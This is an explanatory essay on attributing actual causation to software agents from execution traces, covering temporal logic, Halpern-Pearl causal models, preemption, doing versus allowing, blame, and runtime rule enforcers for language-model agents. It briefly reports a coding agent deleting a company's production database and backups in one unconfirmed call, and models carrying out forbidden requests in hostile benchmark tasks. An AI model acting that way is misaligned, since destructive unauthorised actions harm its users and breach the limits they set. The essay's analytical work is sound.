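# When an agent's action causes an outcome: actual causation and doing versus allowing in execution traces

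## What is an agent trace, and what is being asked of it?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and the particular outcome it brought about, such as the striking of one match and the fire that followed. It differs from a general causal claim, such as "matches start fires." Philosophers have argued about actual causation since Hume, and courts need it to assign liability. Computer scientists now need it too, because software agents act in long sequences, often with several agents acting at once. When something goes wrong, the main evidence is a trace, which is a record of the actions and states in one run of a system. A trace gives the order of events, but that order alone doesn't establish which events produced the outcome or which agent merely let it happen. Several formal theories address these questions.

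Take a small invented log, from a system in which three agents look after one set of records.

| Step | Agent | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Backup agent | No snapshot |
| 1 | Operations agent | Delete records: acknowledged |
| 2 | Cleanup agent | Delete records: acknowledged |
| 3 | (audit) | Records lost |

The question is which agent caused the loss of the records. It seems to be the operations agent, because its command arrived first and left the cleanup agent's command with nothing to remove. But if the operations agent had held back, the cleanup agent would have deleted the same records one step later. The backup agent could also have made both commands harmless by taking a snapshot, but it did not.

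Real incidents can be harder to attribute to a single cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, and the newer backups were on the same volume as the live data, though a three-month-old backup survived. Causation also matters under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal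 link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

### Traces and temporal formulas

For an agent built on a language model, the raw trace is a list of tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write step *i* as a tuple (*nᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *rᵢ*, *i*): the name of the tool, the arguments, the result that came back, and the position in the run. Logicians strip this down further. They fix a set of atoms, basic statements that are each true or false at every step, and treat a trace as a finite sequence of states, where a state is the set of atoms true at that step. Four atoms are enough for the log above:

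- S: the backup agent takes a snapshot.
- A: the operations agent issues its delete command.
- B: the cleanup agent issues its delete command.
- L: the audit finds the records lost.

The log then becomes ∅, {A}, {B}, {L}. An atom missing from a state is false there, so absences are information too. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, represent a trace as a set of time-stamped statements, one for every atom at every step. This log gives sixteen statements, thirteen of which record that something did not happen.

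A temporal formula is a statement about the order of events in a trace. Its usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify concurrent programs that might run forever. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what becomes of it when every run ends, and the finite version goes by the name LTLf. It has two basic temporal operators, "next" and "until", from which "eventually" and "always" follow. (The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then".)

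| Operator | True at step *i* when | Example, true of the log at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Next: X φ | a step *i*+1 exists and φ is true there | X A: the operations agent deletes at the next step |
| Until: φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step *k* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *k* | (¬B) U A: no cleanup command before the operations command |
| Eventually: F φ | φ is true at step *i* or some later step | F L: the loss comes sooner or later |
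| Always: G φ | φ is true at step *i* and every later step | G ¬S: nobody ever takes a snapshot |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. Some formulas behave unexpectedly on finite traces. At the last step, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. On an infinite run, G F φ means that φ recurs forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite run it means only that φ is true at the end. The log therefore satisfies G F L because its last entry is the loss. Rules that tie one event to another keep their usual meaning. Elkoussy and Perez give the example G(search → F cite), which requires a citation to follow every search. A monitor can block a call that would break an ordering rule, but it cannot establish that an "eventually" has failed until the run is over.

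This is the standard way of checking what agents do. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and find that temporal logic dominates work on specifying safety rules for agents built on language models. They count a plan as safe when its finite trace satisfies the rule under LTLf. A typical rule requires authentication before data access.

Such a formula cannot express an option that nobody took. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that, in planning, LTLf can express that an action occurs only if its precondition holds, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds, because its formulas concern runs that happen, not runs that could have happened. Whether the records would have survived if the operations agent had held back depends on a run that is not in the log.

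### Causal models and interventions

A causal model supplies the missing runs. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines it as a set of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a choice of values for them is called a context. Every other variable has one equation, which determines its value from the values of the rest. Each equation represents a distinct mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left.

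For the log, the context settles which agents act, and so fixes S, A and B. Two further variables, HA and HB, have the value 1 if the operations agent's command or the cleanup agent's command, respectively, is the one that removed the records. The equations are:

- HA = A
- HB = B ∧ ¬HA
- L = (HA ∨ HB) ∧ ¬S

The operations agent's command removes the records if the agent issues it. The cleanup agent's command removes them only if the operations agent's command has not already done so. The records are lost if either command removed them and no snapshot exists. This pattern comes from a standard example by the philosopher David Lewis, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) puts into equations. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's hits the intact bottle only if Suzy's has not already hit it.

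The middle equation, HB = B ∧ ¬HA, cannot be derived from the log alone, because both delete commands received the same acknowledgement. Writing it requires knowing how the storage system treats a second deletion. At PocketOS, the backups shared a volume with the live data, which is likewise a fact about mechanism that a bare list of calls would not contain.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recomputes only the variables that depend on it. Setting A to 0 in the log above, written A ← 0, gives HA = 0, so HB = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1 and L = (0 ∨ 1) ∧ ¬0 = 1, and the records are still lost. With S ← 1 instead, L = (1 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬1 = 0, and they survive. An intervention doesn't change the variable's causes. If one sets L to 0 by restoring the records by hand, A stays at 1, because the operations agent still issued its command. Halpern and Pearl mostly confine themselves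 to models without feedback, where one can compute the variables in order and every context yields exactly one solution.

Halpern and Pearl explain causation with a model that already contains causal mechanisms, and they do not try to reduce causation to something else. They respond to the concern that this may seem circular by distinguishing the general knowledge in the equations, such as that lightning can start forest fires, from the question about one occasion, such as whether arson caused a particular fire.

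The log is one of three variants of the story, which differ in who acts and how the commands interact. No one takes a snapshot in any of them.

| Variant | What happens | Equations | Values | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | Only the operations agent deletes | HA = A; HB = B ∧ ¬HA; L = (HA ∨ HB) ∧ ¬S | S=0, A=1, B=0, HA=1, HB=0, L=1 | ∅, {A}, ∅, {L} |
| PREEMPTION | Both issue the command; the operations agent's comes first | The same as in BASE | S=0, A=1, B=1, HA=1, HB=0, L=1 | ∅, {A}, {B}, {L} |
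| OVERDETERMINATION | Both commands land together, at step 1 | L = (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬S | S=0, A=1, B=1, L=1 | ∅, {A, B}, ∅, {L} |

In PREEMPTION, one action brings about the outcome and cuts off another that would have done so. In OVERDETERMINATION, two actions bring it about together, though each alone was enough. Substituting the equations for HA and HB into the equation for L in PREEMPTION gives L = (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬S, which is the equation of OVERDETERMINATION. Any difference between the cases therefore lies in the intermediate variables, and a model that omits them cannot distinguish the cases. Halpern and Pearl readily accept this. They hold that every causal claim is relative to a model, that two closely related models can yield opposite verdicts, and that the debate should be about which model represents the situation better.

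### Order, cause, and doing or allowing

The trace alone is enough to tell whether the action came before the outcome. The formula F(A ∧ F L) is true when the operations agent issues its command and the loss comes then or later. PREEMPTION satisfies this formula and also F(B ∧ F L), the corresponding formula for the cleanup agent, so this test does not distinguish the two agents.

Most people would distinguish the cases when asked whether the action caused the outcome. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the legal literature in which two fires advance on a house. The first to arrive burns it down, but the second would have done so otherwise. They consider the first fire the actual cause, and add that many juries would too. PREEMPTION has the same structure, and their formal definition of an actual cause is meant to yield that verdict from the equations.

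Whether the agent did the harm or allowed it is a separate question, as BASE shows. The records survive if A is set to 0, and they also survive if S is set to 1, so the loss depends on the deletion and on the missing snapshot in the same way. Yet it is natural to say that the operations agent destroyed the records and the backup agent allowed their loss. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, distinguish making something happen from merely letting it happen.

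Whether an action appears in the log may not settle whether the agent did harm or merely allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects cases in which someone seems to do harm by not acting, or merely to allow it by acting. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and does not merely allow someone to spoil it. A benefactor who telephones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment, so that a child starves, has acted, but seems only to have let the child die. Not everyone accepts these descriptions. Intention is a separate matter, since a driver who hits a pedestrian unawares has killed without meaning to, while a man may deliberately let a child drown to inherit the child's fortune. Philosophers also dispute exactly where the line between doing and allowing falls.

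### Why moralists care

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, deny this. If there is no moral difference, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and disease ought to cause an outcry. James Rachels argued against the difference with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and refrains from saving him. Smith's conduct seems no worse than Jones's, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Jonathan Bennett also denies that the distinction matters in itself, and argues that it appeals to us because killing is usually easier to avoid than letting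 die.

Warren Quinn answered that the distinction affects what it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less reason than a neighbour does to enter your home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Quinn and Philippa Foot both trace the difference to rights, holding that a right against interference is generally stronger than a right to aid. Quinn's reply to Rachels seems right, since neither Smith nor Jones has any excuse, so their cases cannot test how good an excuse each would need. But the reply does not show that rights against interference are in fact stronger. Quinn argues that unless these rights take priority, a person's body is not truly his own. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn has not identified anything about these rights that makes them especially worth respecting.

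### Cause and blame

An agent can cause a harm without being to blame for it. De Giacomo and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition for moral and legal responsibility, which also depend on, among other things, what the agent knew and what it was trying to do. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2018) give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient because the doctor did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They also describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. Only the marksman with live bullets causes the prisoner's death, but on Chockler and Halpern's measure each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

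In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much more probable an act made the outcome than an alternative act would have, and reduce this amount if the alternative was costly. If the chance of a deletion in BASE was 0.1 before step 0, the backup agent raised the probability of loss from 0 to 0.1 by skipping the snapshot. Its degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.1, even though the loss occurred. If a snapshot costs 2 units more than doing nothing and the modeller has set the weighting constant *N* at 10, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.1 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.08.

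The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not excuse a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings; they would use the probabilities that a doctor who had read them would have had. The PocketOS case can be treated the same way. When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the command would affect only a test environment and had not read the documentation, though this reply may not be reliable evidence of how the deletion came about.

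Intention is separate from both cause and blameworthiness. Roughly, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one causes and foresees that person's death but does not intend it.

Ordinary people also make some of these distinctions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants in Britain and the United States read about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, and rate each of them on several scales from 0 to 100. In one version, the user ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out. Participants gave the AI 62 and the user 82 for causing the outcome, a gap of 20 points. For blame, they gave the AI 47 and the user 87, a gap of about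 40. But their ratings of how likely the outcome would have been without the AI did not differ significantly from their ratings of how likely it would have been without the user.

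## Why can the order of events not show what caused what?

The formula F(A ∧ F L) means "the operations agent deletes, and the records are lost". If we read it as a causal claim, we identify the right agent in BASE. In PREEMPTION, the matching formula for the cleanup agent is also true, so the same reading leads us to blame that agent for the loss even though its command removed nothing. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) quotes David Hume's definition of a cause as "an object followed by another", where the second would never have existed without the first. The formula expresses only the first half of that definition, the order of events.

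An earlier act can be wrong and still not cause the outcome that follows it. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) takes an example from the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and snorts cocaine before take-off and the plane later goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the cause of the dive was a component that the maintenance staff should have replaced.

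A stricter formula might require the operations agent to have deleted first: ((¬B) U A) ∧ F L. The log satisfies this formula but not its counterpart for the cleanup agent, ((¬A) U B) ∧ F L. This gives the right answer for PREEMPTION, but only because of how this particular storage system works.

Omissions fare worse. Write Sᵢ for "agent *i* takes a snapshot". The formula G ¬Sᵢ ∧ F L, "agent *i* never took a snapshot, and the records were lost", is true of the backup agent. It is equally true of the operations agent, the cleanup agent and, if the company has one, the agent that answers customers' email. To single out the backup agent one must add that it could have taken a snapshot, or that somebody expected it to, and neither of these is an event in the log. (Which of these countless omissions are causes is a problem for any theory of causation, and a later section takes it up.)

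The order of events in a log may itself be uncertain. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors use audit logs, point out that timestamps from two different clocks show which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' possible errors. If each agent's clock may be off by two seconds, commands stamped three seconds apart could have come in either order. Such errors are common. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, which found that only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock.

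Researchers on distributed systems have a better notion of order, which they confusingly also call causal. One event causally precedes another if a chain of local steps and messages leads from the first to the second. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses this order to control what agents may decide. In its example, one agent tests a patch and another decides whether to merge it. The tests pass and a later test fails, but the second agent decides to merge before the message about the failure arrives. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the merge, even though the failure cannot have influenced the decision.

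This kind of order can rule out causes but does little to identify them, since in PREEMPTION both delete commands reached the storage system before the audit did, and so both causally precede the loss. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), an earlier version of the work by Datta and colleagues, calls this order a much coarser notion than actual causation. Datta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. All three lie. The user's program waits for all three replies, so each reply causally precedes the break-in that follows, but any two false replies would have been enough. Their method therefore treats one reply as having merely let the program proceed, which yields three independent causes, one for each choice of which notary's reply to treat this way. To find these causes, the investigator needs the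 agents' programs as well as the log, to work out whether some of the logged actions would have produced the violation without the rest.

### Two systems with the same log

The problem extends beyond a few badly chosen formulas. Suppose that in a second storage system, the operations agent's command reaches an unused, stale copy of the records. The system acknowledges the command as usual. One step later, the cleanup agent's command reaches the live records and removes them.

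| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Who removes the live records | HA = A; HB = B ∧ ¬HA | HA = 0; HB = B |
| Loss | L = (HA ∨ HB) ∧ ¬S | L = (HA ∨ HB) ∧ ¬S |
| Values when both agents delete | HA=1, HB=0, L=1 | HA=0, HB=1, L=1 |
| Trace | ∅, {A}, {B}, {L} | ∅, {A}, {B}, {L} |
| L after A ← 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L after B ← 0 | 1 | 0 |

The argument then takes four steps.

1. Whether a temporal formula is true of a trace depends only on which atoms are true at which steps of that trace. Identical traces therefore satisfy exactly the same formulas, however complicated the formulas are.
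2. The two systems produce identical traces over S, A, B and L.
3. The causes differ. In the first system the operations agent's command destroyed the records, and in the second the cleanup agent's did.
4. Suppose some formula were true of a trace exactly when the operations agent caused the loss. It would have to be true of the first system's trace and false of the second's. By steps 1 and 2 it has the same truth value for both, so there is no such formula.

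The argument still holds if someone rejects step 3 because the records in the first system would have been lost anyway, so that the operations agent did not really cause the loss. On the plain but-for test, the cleanup agent's command is a cause in the second system but not in the first (see the last row of the table), and no formula over the log can express that difference either. The stricter formula, which attributes the loss to whoever deleted first, is true in both systems and so gives the wrong answer in the second.

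The argument applies to every procedure whose only input is the log, so it doesn't depend on any weakness of temporal logic. An engineer or a language model might guess correctly from the four entries that the first deletion caused the damage, but the guess would rely on knowing how storage systems usually behave.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) study the general case in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They call two models, each taken with its context, history-equivalent if both yield the observed values. Such models can still give different results under interventions, and they prove that more data of the same kind need not help. Suppose the data never include the situation that would tell two candidate models apart. Then, however much data a learner has, its expected error rate about interventions is at least half the proportion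 of interventions on which the models differ, for at least one of the two models. For the storage systems, let the interventions be A ← 0 and B ← 0. The systems give different values of L under one of the two, so the bound is ½ × ½ = ¼, the same error rate as choosing a system by coin toss.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits in which ink colour correlated with digit size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits.

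Logs from other days could help tell the two systems apart if they included a day when the operations agent deletes and the cleanup agent does not. On such a day, the first system loses the records and the second keeps them. But if the cleanup agent always runs an hour after the operations agent, the logs contain no such day, and somebody has to stop the cleanup agent from running and check whether the records are still lost.

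### Does richer logging help?

A more detailed log can distinguish the two systems. If the storage system also records HA and HB, the first system's trace becomes ∅, {A, HA}, {B}, {L} and the second's becomes ∅, {A}, {B, HB}, {L}. F(HA ∧ F L) is then true of the first and false of the second, as it should be.

The formula gives the right answer only because the component that wrote the HA entry had already determined which command did the damage. If that component wrote HA after every acknowledged deletion by the operations agent, the formula would again be wrong in the second system.

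Causal modellers do much the same. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) adds variables for whose rock hit to the model of Suzy and Billy's throws, so that the model can represent Suzy's rock hitting first. Halpern and Pearl also mention a blunter method, in which the bottle variable takes the value 1 if Suzy's rock shattered it and 2 if Billy's did, so a reader could find the cause directly in a log that recorded this variable.

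A better version of the reply is to add log entries that don't attribute the outcome to anyone. Suppose the log includes R at each step where the live records still exist. The first system then gives {R}, {A}, {B}, {L}, because the records are gone by the end of step 1. The second gives {R}, {A, R}, {B}, {L}, so the traces differ. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar treatment of the rock-throwing case, with separate variables for whether the bottle is hit and whether it is shattered at each moment. Suzy's throw comes out as the cause even though no variable specifies whose rock hit. *Causality & Control Flow* (2019) also represents the order of the throws with separate variables.

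Both of these treatments, however, supply equations along with the values. The values alone also fit a third system, in which a retention timer wipes the live records at step 1 and both agents' commands go to the stale copy. Its trace is {R}, {A}, {B}, {L}, the same as the first system's, but neither agent caused the loss. For any log, we can imagine a system that makes the log's atoms true on a fixed timetable, with no event depending on any other. In practice, anyone would dismiss such a system because of what they know about the real one, but the log does not supply that knowledge.

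Richer logging is still worth having. An entry reading "0 records removed" beside the cleanup agent's command would rightly satisfy most investigators if they trusted the component that wrote it. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) combines the log with a model of the system and a model of the world, and sensibly aims only to produce a list of candidate causes for people to examine. It also notes that a logging mechanism can record only events that its designers expected and could observe. A retention timer that everyone had forgotten would therefore leave no entry.

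### Properties that compare runs

The last row of the table distinguished the two systems by considering a run that did not happen. Computer scientists call this kind of property a hyperproperty. It is a property of a whole set of runs and is checked by comparing them, whereas an ordinary trace property can be checked on one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, according to the survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), and the standard examples come from computer security.

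Suppose a service must not leak a secret through its public output. A single run in which the output is 7 is no evidence either way. One needs a second run with the same public input and a different secret, and if its output is 8, the service leaks. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, observe that LTL can refer to only one run at a time. Their extension, HyperLTL, adds quantifiers over runs. With π and π′ standing for runs, the requirement becomes

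∀π ∀π′: G(inputπ ↔ inputπ′) → G(outputπ ↔ outputπ′).

The but-for test has a similar form. Let π be the run in the log, and assume that each storage system's possible runs include every combination of choices by the three agents. The loss depends on the cleanup agent's command if

∀π′: (G(Sπ′ ↔ Sπ) ∧ G(Aπ′ ↔ Aπ) ∧ G ¬Bπ′) → G ¬Lπ′.

The condition is that no loss occurs in any run where the other two agents act as they did and the cleanup agent never deletes. It fails in the first system, which has the run ∅, {A}, ∅, {L}. It holds in the second system, where the only matching run is ∅, {A}, ∅, ∅. The assumption about possible runs matters because if the cleanup agent deleted in every run the system allows, the condition would be true simply because there would be no run to test it.

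*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) states that counterfactual causality is a hyperproperty and uses the system's other runs to derive a temporal formula for the cause, as a later section describes. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adds an operator for "if this had been so, that would have been so" to temporal logic. Each formula has a truth value on a single trace, but that value also depends on a fixed universe of other traces, ranked by how similar they are to the actual one. The paper checks such formulas by translating them into a logic of hyperproperties. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) obtains the other traces by changing the system's state and following its transition rules from there, which requires a model of the system.

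Comparing runs is necessary, but comparing them over only the four atoms S, A, B and L is not enough for PREEMPTION. A second storage system could queue the operations agent's command until after step 2 and carry out the cleanup agent's at once. Its equations are HB = B, HA = A ∧ ¬HB and L = (HA ∨ HB) ∧ ¬S. Substitution gives L = (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬S, as in the first system, so the two systems have the same possible runs over these atoms, identical at every step. Yet when both agents delete, the operations agent's command removes the records in the first system and the cleanup agent's removes them in the second. Comparing runs can reveal this difference only if the runs also include intermediate events such as HA and HB.

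### Duties that are only about order

For all that, a great many of the rules people want agents to follow make no causal claim, and for these a trace is all one needs. A customer-service agent must confirm who the user is before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that enforces such rules. Its language has predicates such as Before, After and Seq (one call followed by another). Leaving aside conditions on the calls' arguments and results, Before(*P*, *P*′) means

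∀*t*: (the call at *t* is *P*) → ∃*t*′ < *t*: (the call at *t*′ is *P*′).

When the language model generates a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and uses an automated solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant.

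The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, and added hostile tasks in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every run. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, followed the policy in only 23.5% of the hostile retail tasks and carried out the forbidden request in 29.4%. The same model's success rate on normal retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5% with Agent-C, so the rules did not hinder ordinary work. The researchers defined harm, too, as a pattern in the trace. They listed the malicious calls for each hostile task and counted a run as harmful if the agent made them in breach of the policy. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools, which would be false of three agents that share one set of records.

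Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL framework covers a wider range of rules, including which calls an agent must make, how often, in what order and with what arguments. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. Blocking a violating call once, with a warning, raised the average score of five of the seven models tested, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96, and slightly lowered the other two. Ending the run after repeated violations was riskier and left three models scoring lower than they had with no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward in training a small model, whose accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%. However, models with higher compliance scores were not always more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance score of 0.74 and answered 94% of the tasks correctly, while Qwen3-Next-80B had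 a score of 0.87 and answered 43% correctly.

One of AgentLTL's rules comes close to a causal claim. It counts an answer about a code repository as grounded if every name in the answer appeared in some tool's output. But a name's presence in the output does not show whether the agent got it from the tool or recalled it from training. A refusal passes automatically because it contains no names. The rule classed 20.9% of answers as grounded, while a language model that read the whole trace and judged whether it supported every claim in the answer accepted only 6.4%. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their language cannot express hyperproperties, such as the requirement that parallel tool calls not interfere with one another.

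An agent may leave some duties until the end of a run. To enforce them, *MENTOR* (2026), a newer checker based on LTL, treats ending the run as another call and blocks it while the task is incomplete. Agent-C also checks whether the rules allow the run to stop.

Suppose the company in the deletion log example requires a snapshot before any deletion. Both the operations agent and the cleanup agent broke this rule, and we can establish that without knowing which of them destroyed the records, or whether the records were destroyed at all. A checker enforcing the rule would have blocked both commands, and the records would have survived. For prevention, a rule of this type is often enough.

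Causation matters when a duty concerns an outcome, as in "do not destroy customers' records", or when someone has to answer for an outcome afterwards. Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, write an agent's moral values as LTL formulas, but they also evaluate the agent's plans by separate criteria based on the responsibility it can anticipate. Datta and colleagues give a legal example of the same distinction. A pilot who drinks before a flight may lose his licence for that alone, but a court could convict him of manslaughter only if it found that his drinking caused the plane to crash.

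## How do the Halpern-Pearl definitions identify a cause?

Lawyers have a standard test for causation. They ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and an event that passes this test is a but-for cause. In a causal model, *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting *X* to some other value would have prevented the outcome. The test works in BASE. Setting A ← 0 gives HA = 0, HB = 0 ∧ ¬0 = 0 and L = (0 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬0 = 0, so the records survive and the operations agent's deletion is a but-for cause of their loss. (So is the missing snapshot, which a later section takes up.)

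The but-for test fails in PREEMPTION. As shown earlier, the records are still lost with A ← 0, because the cleanup agent's command removes them instead. They are also lost with B ← 0 (HA = 1, HB = 0, L = 1). Neither deletion is therefore a but-for cause, and each agent's owner could truthfully say that the loss would have happened anyway.

Describing the outcome more finely does not rescue the but-for test. Without the operations agent's command, the records would not have been gone by the end of step 1. But L stands for what the audit finds at step 3, and the audit would have found the same thing at the same time whichever command removed the records. Halpern and Pearl make this point about Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Suzy's throw is also a cause of Joe's not drinking from the bottle that night, though he would have gone without in just the same way if Billy's rock had broken it. Finer descriptions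 also make the test count too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning burns it down in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, yet Bennett thought it absurd to say that delaying a fire causes it. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the rain a cause of the fire's happening in June, but not of there being a fire.

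David Lewis proposed a different solution in 1973, in which a cause need only be linked to its effect by a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. This works when the first action stops its rival early. If the operations agent's command had locked the cleanup agent out, no second command would have gone out, and the loss would have depended on HA, which depends on A. PREEMPTION is a case of late preemption, in which the rival process keeps running until the effect has already occurred. Setting HA to 0 here lets the cleanup agent's command take effect, so L does not depend on HA and the chain breaks. Lewis later amended his criterion to deal with such cases.

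### The modified definition

Halpern and Pearl apply the but-for test while holding other variables fixed. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), these definitions are still the most influential account of actual causation, but no definition is generally accepted and some authors have given up looking for a single one.

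The 2015 version is the easiest to state. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, counts *X* = *x* as an actual cause of φ in a model *M* and context *u* if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ.
- AC2: There is a set *W* of variables outside *X*, with actual values *w*, and a setting *x*′ of *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
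- AC3: No smaller part of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

| Symbol | Meaning | When we test A in PREEMPTION |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | the model: variables and equations | the equations for HA, HB and L |
| *u* | the context | whatever makes S = 0, A = 1 and B = 1 |
| *X*, *x* | the candidate cause (one or more variables) and its actual value | A, 1 |
| *x*′ | the alternative value | 0 |
| φ | the outcome | L = 1 |
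| *W*, *w* | the contingency (the variables held fixed) and their actual values | HB, 0 |
| ⊨ | the statement on the right is true in the model and context on the left | |
| [*Y* ← *y*] φ | φ would be true after an intervention that sets *Y* to *y* | [A ← 0] (L = 1) is true |

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is a but-for test in which the investigator may hold a set of facts, *W*, as they actually were. AC3 requires that the cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, as Halpern observes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. When *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause under this version and the two earlier ones.

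### Testing the two agents

The case against the operations agent goes as follows.

1. A = 1 and L = 1, so AC1 holds.
2. HB was in fact 0, because the cleanup agent's command removed nothing. Put HB in the contingency.
3. Set A ← 0 and HB ← 0.
4. HA = A = 0.
5. The equation for HB would now give 1, but the intervention keeps it at 0.
6. L = (0 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬0 = 0. The records survive, so AC2 holds.
7. A is a single variable, so there is nothing to remove and AC3 holds.

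We set B ← 0 and look for facts to hold fixed that would save the records. Apart from the outcome, the candidates are S = 0, A = 1, HA = 1 and HB = 0, which give sixteen contingencies. HA is 1 in every contingency, either because we hold it there or because it follows from A = 1. So L = (1 ∨ HB) ∧ ¬0 = 1, and AC2 fails. Repeating the argument used for the operations agent would require holding HA at 0, but its actual value was 1.

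B is not part of a larger cause either. Setting both A and B to 0 saves the records, but so does setting A alone to 0 while holding HB at 0, and AC3 therefore removes B. AC3 also removes B when we pair it with HA or S.

This is Lewis's case of Suzy and Billy, with commands instead of throws and a snapshot added. Halpern took the idea for the 2015 version from how that case is argued. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, people point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. An investigator who points to "0 records removed" beside the cleanup agent's command argues the same way.

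It may seem that HA and HB build the answer into the model, since they record whose command removed the records. The time-indexed treatment of the rock throws by Halpern and Pearl, mentioned earlier, answers this worry, and it carries over to the log. Let R₁ be 1 if the records still exist after step 1, and D₂ be 1 if anything removes them at step 2. Then:

- R₁ = ¬A
- D₂ = B ∧ R₁
- L = (¬R₁ ∨ D₂) ∧ ¬S

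In PREEMPTION, R₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0. If we hold D₂ at 0 and set A ← 0, then R₁ = 1 and L = (0 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬0 = 0, so the operations agent's deletion is a cause. If we set B ← 0 instead, R₁ is still 0 and the records are still lost, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The verdicts are the same, even though the model no longer has a variable for which agent caused the loss.

### The 2001 and 2005 versions

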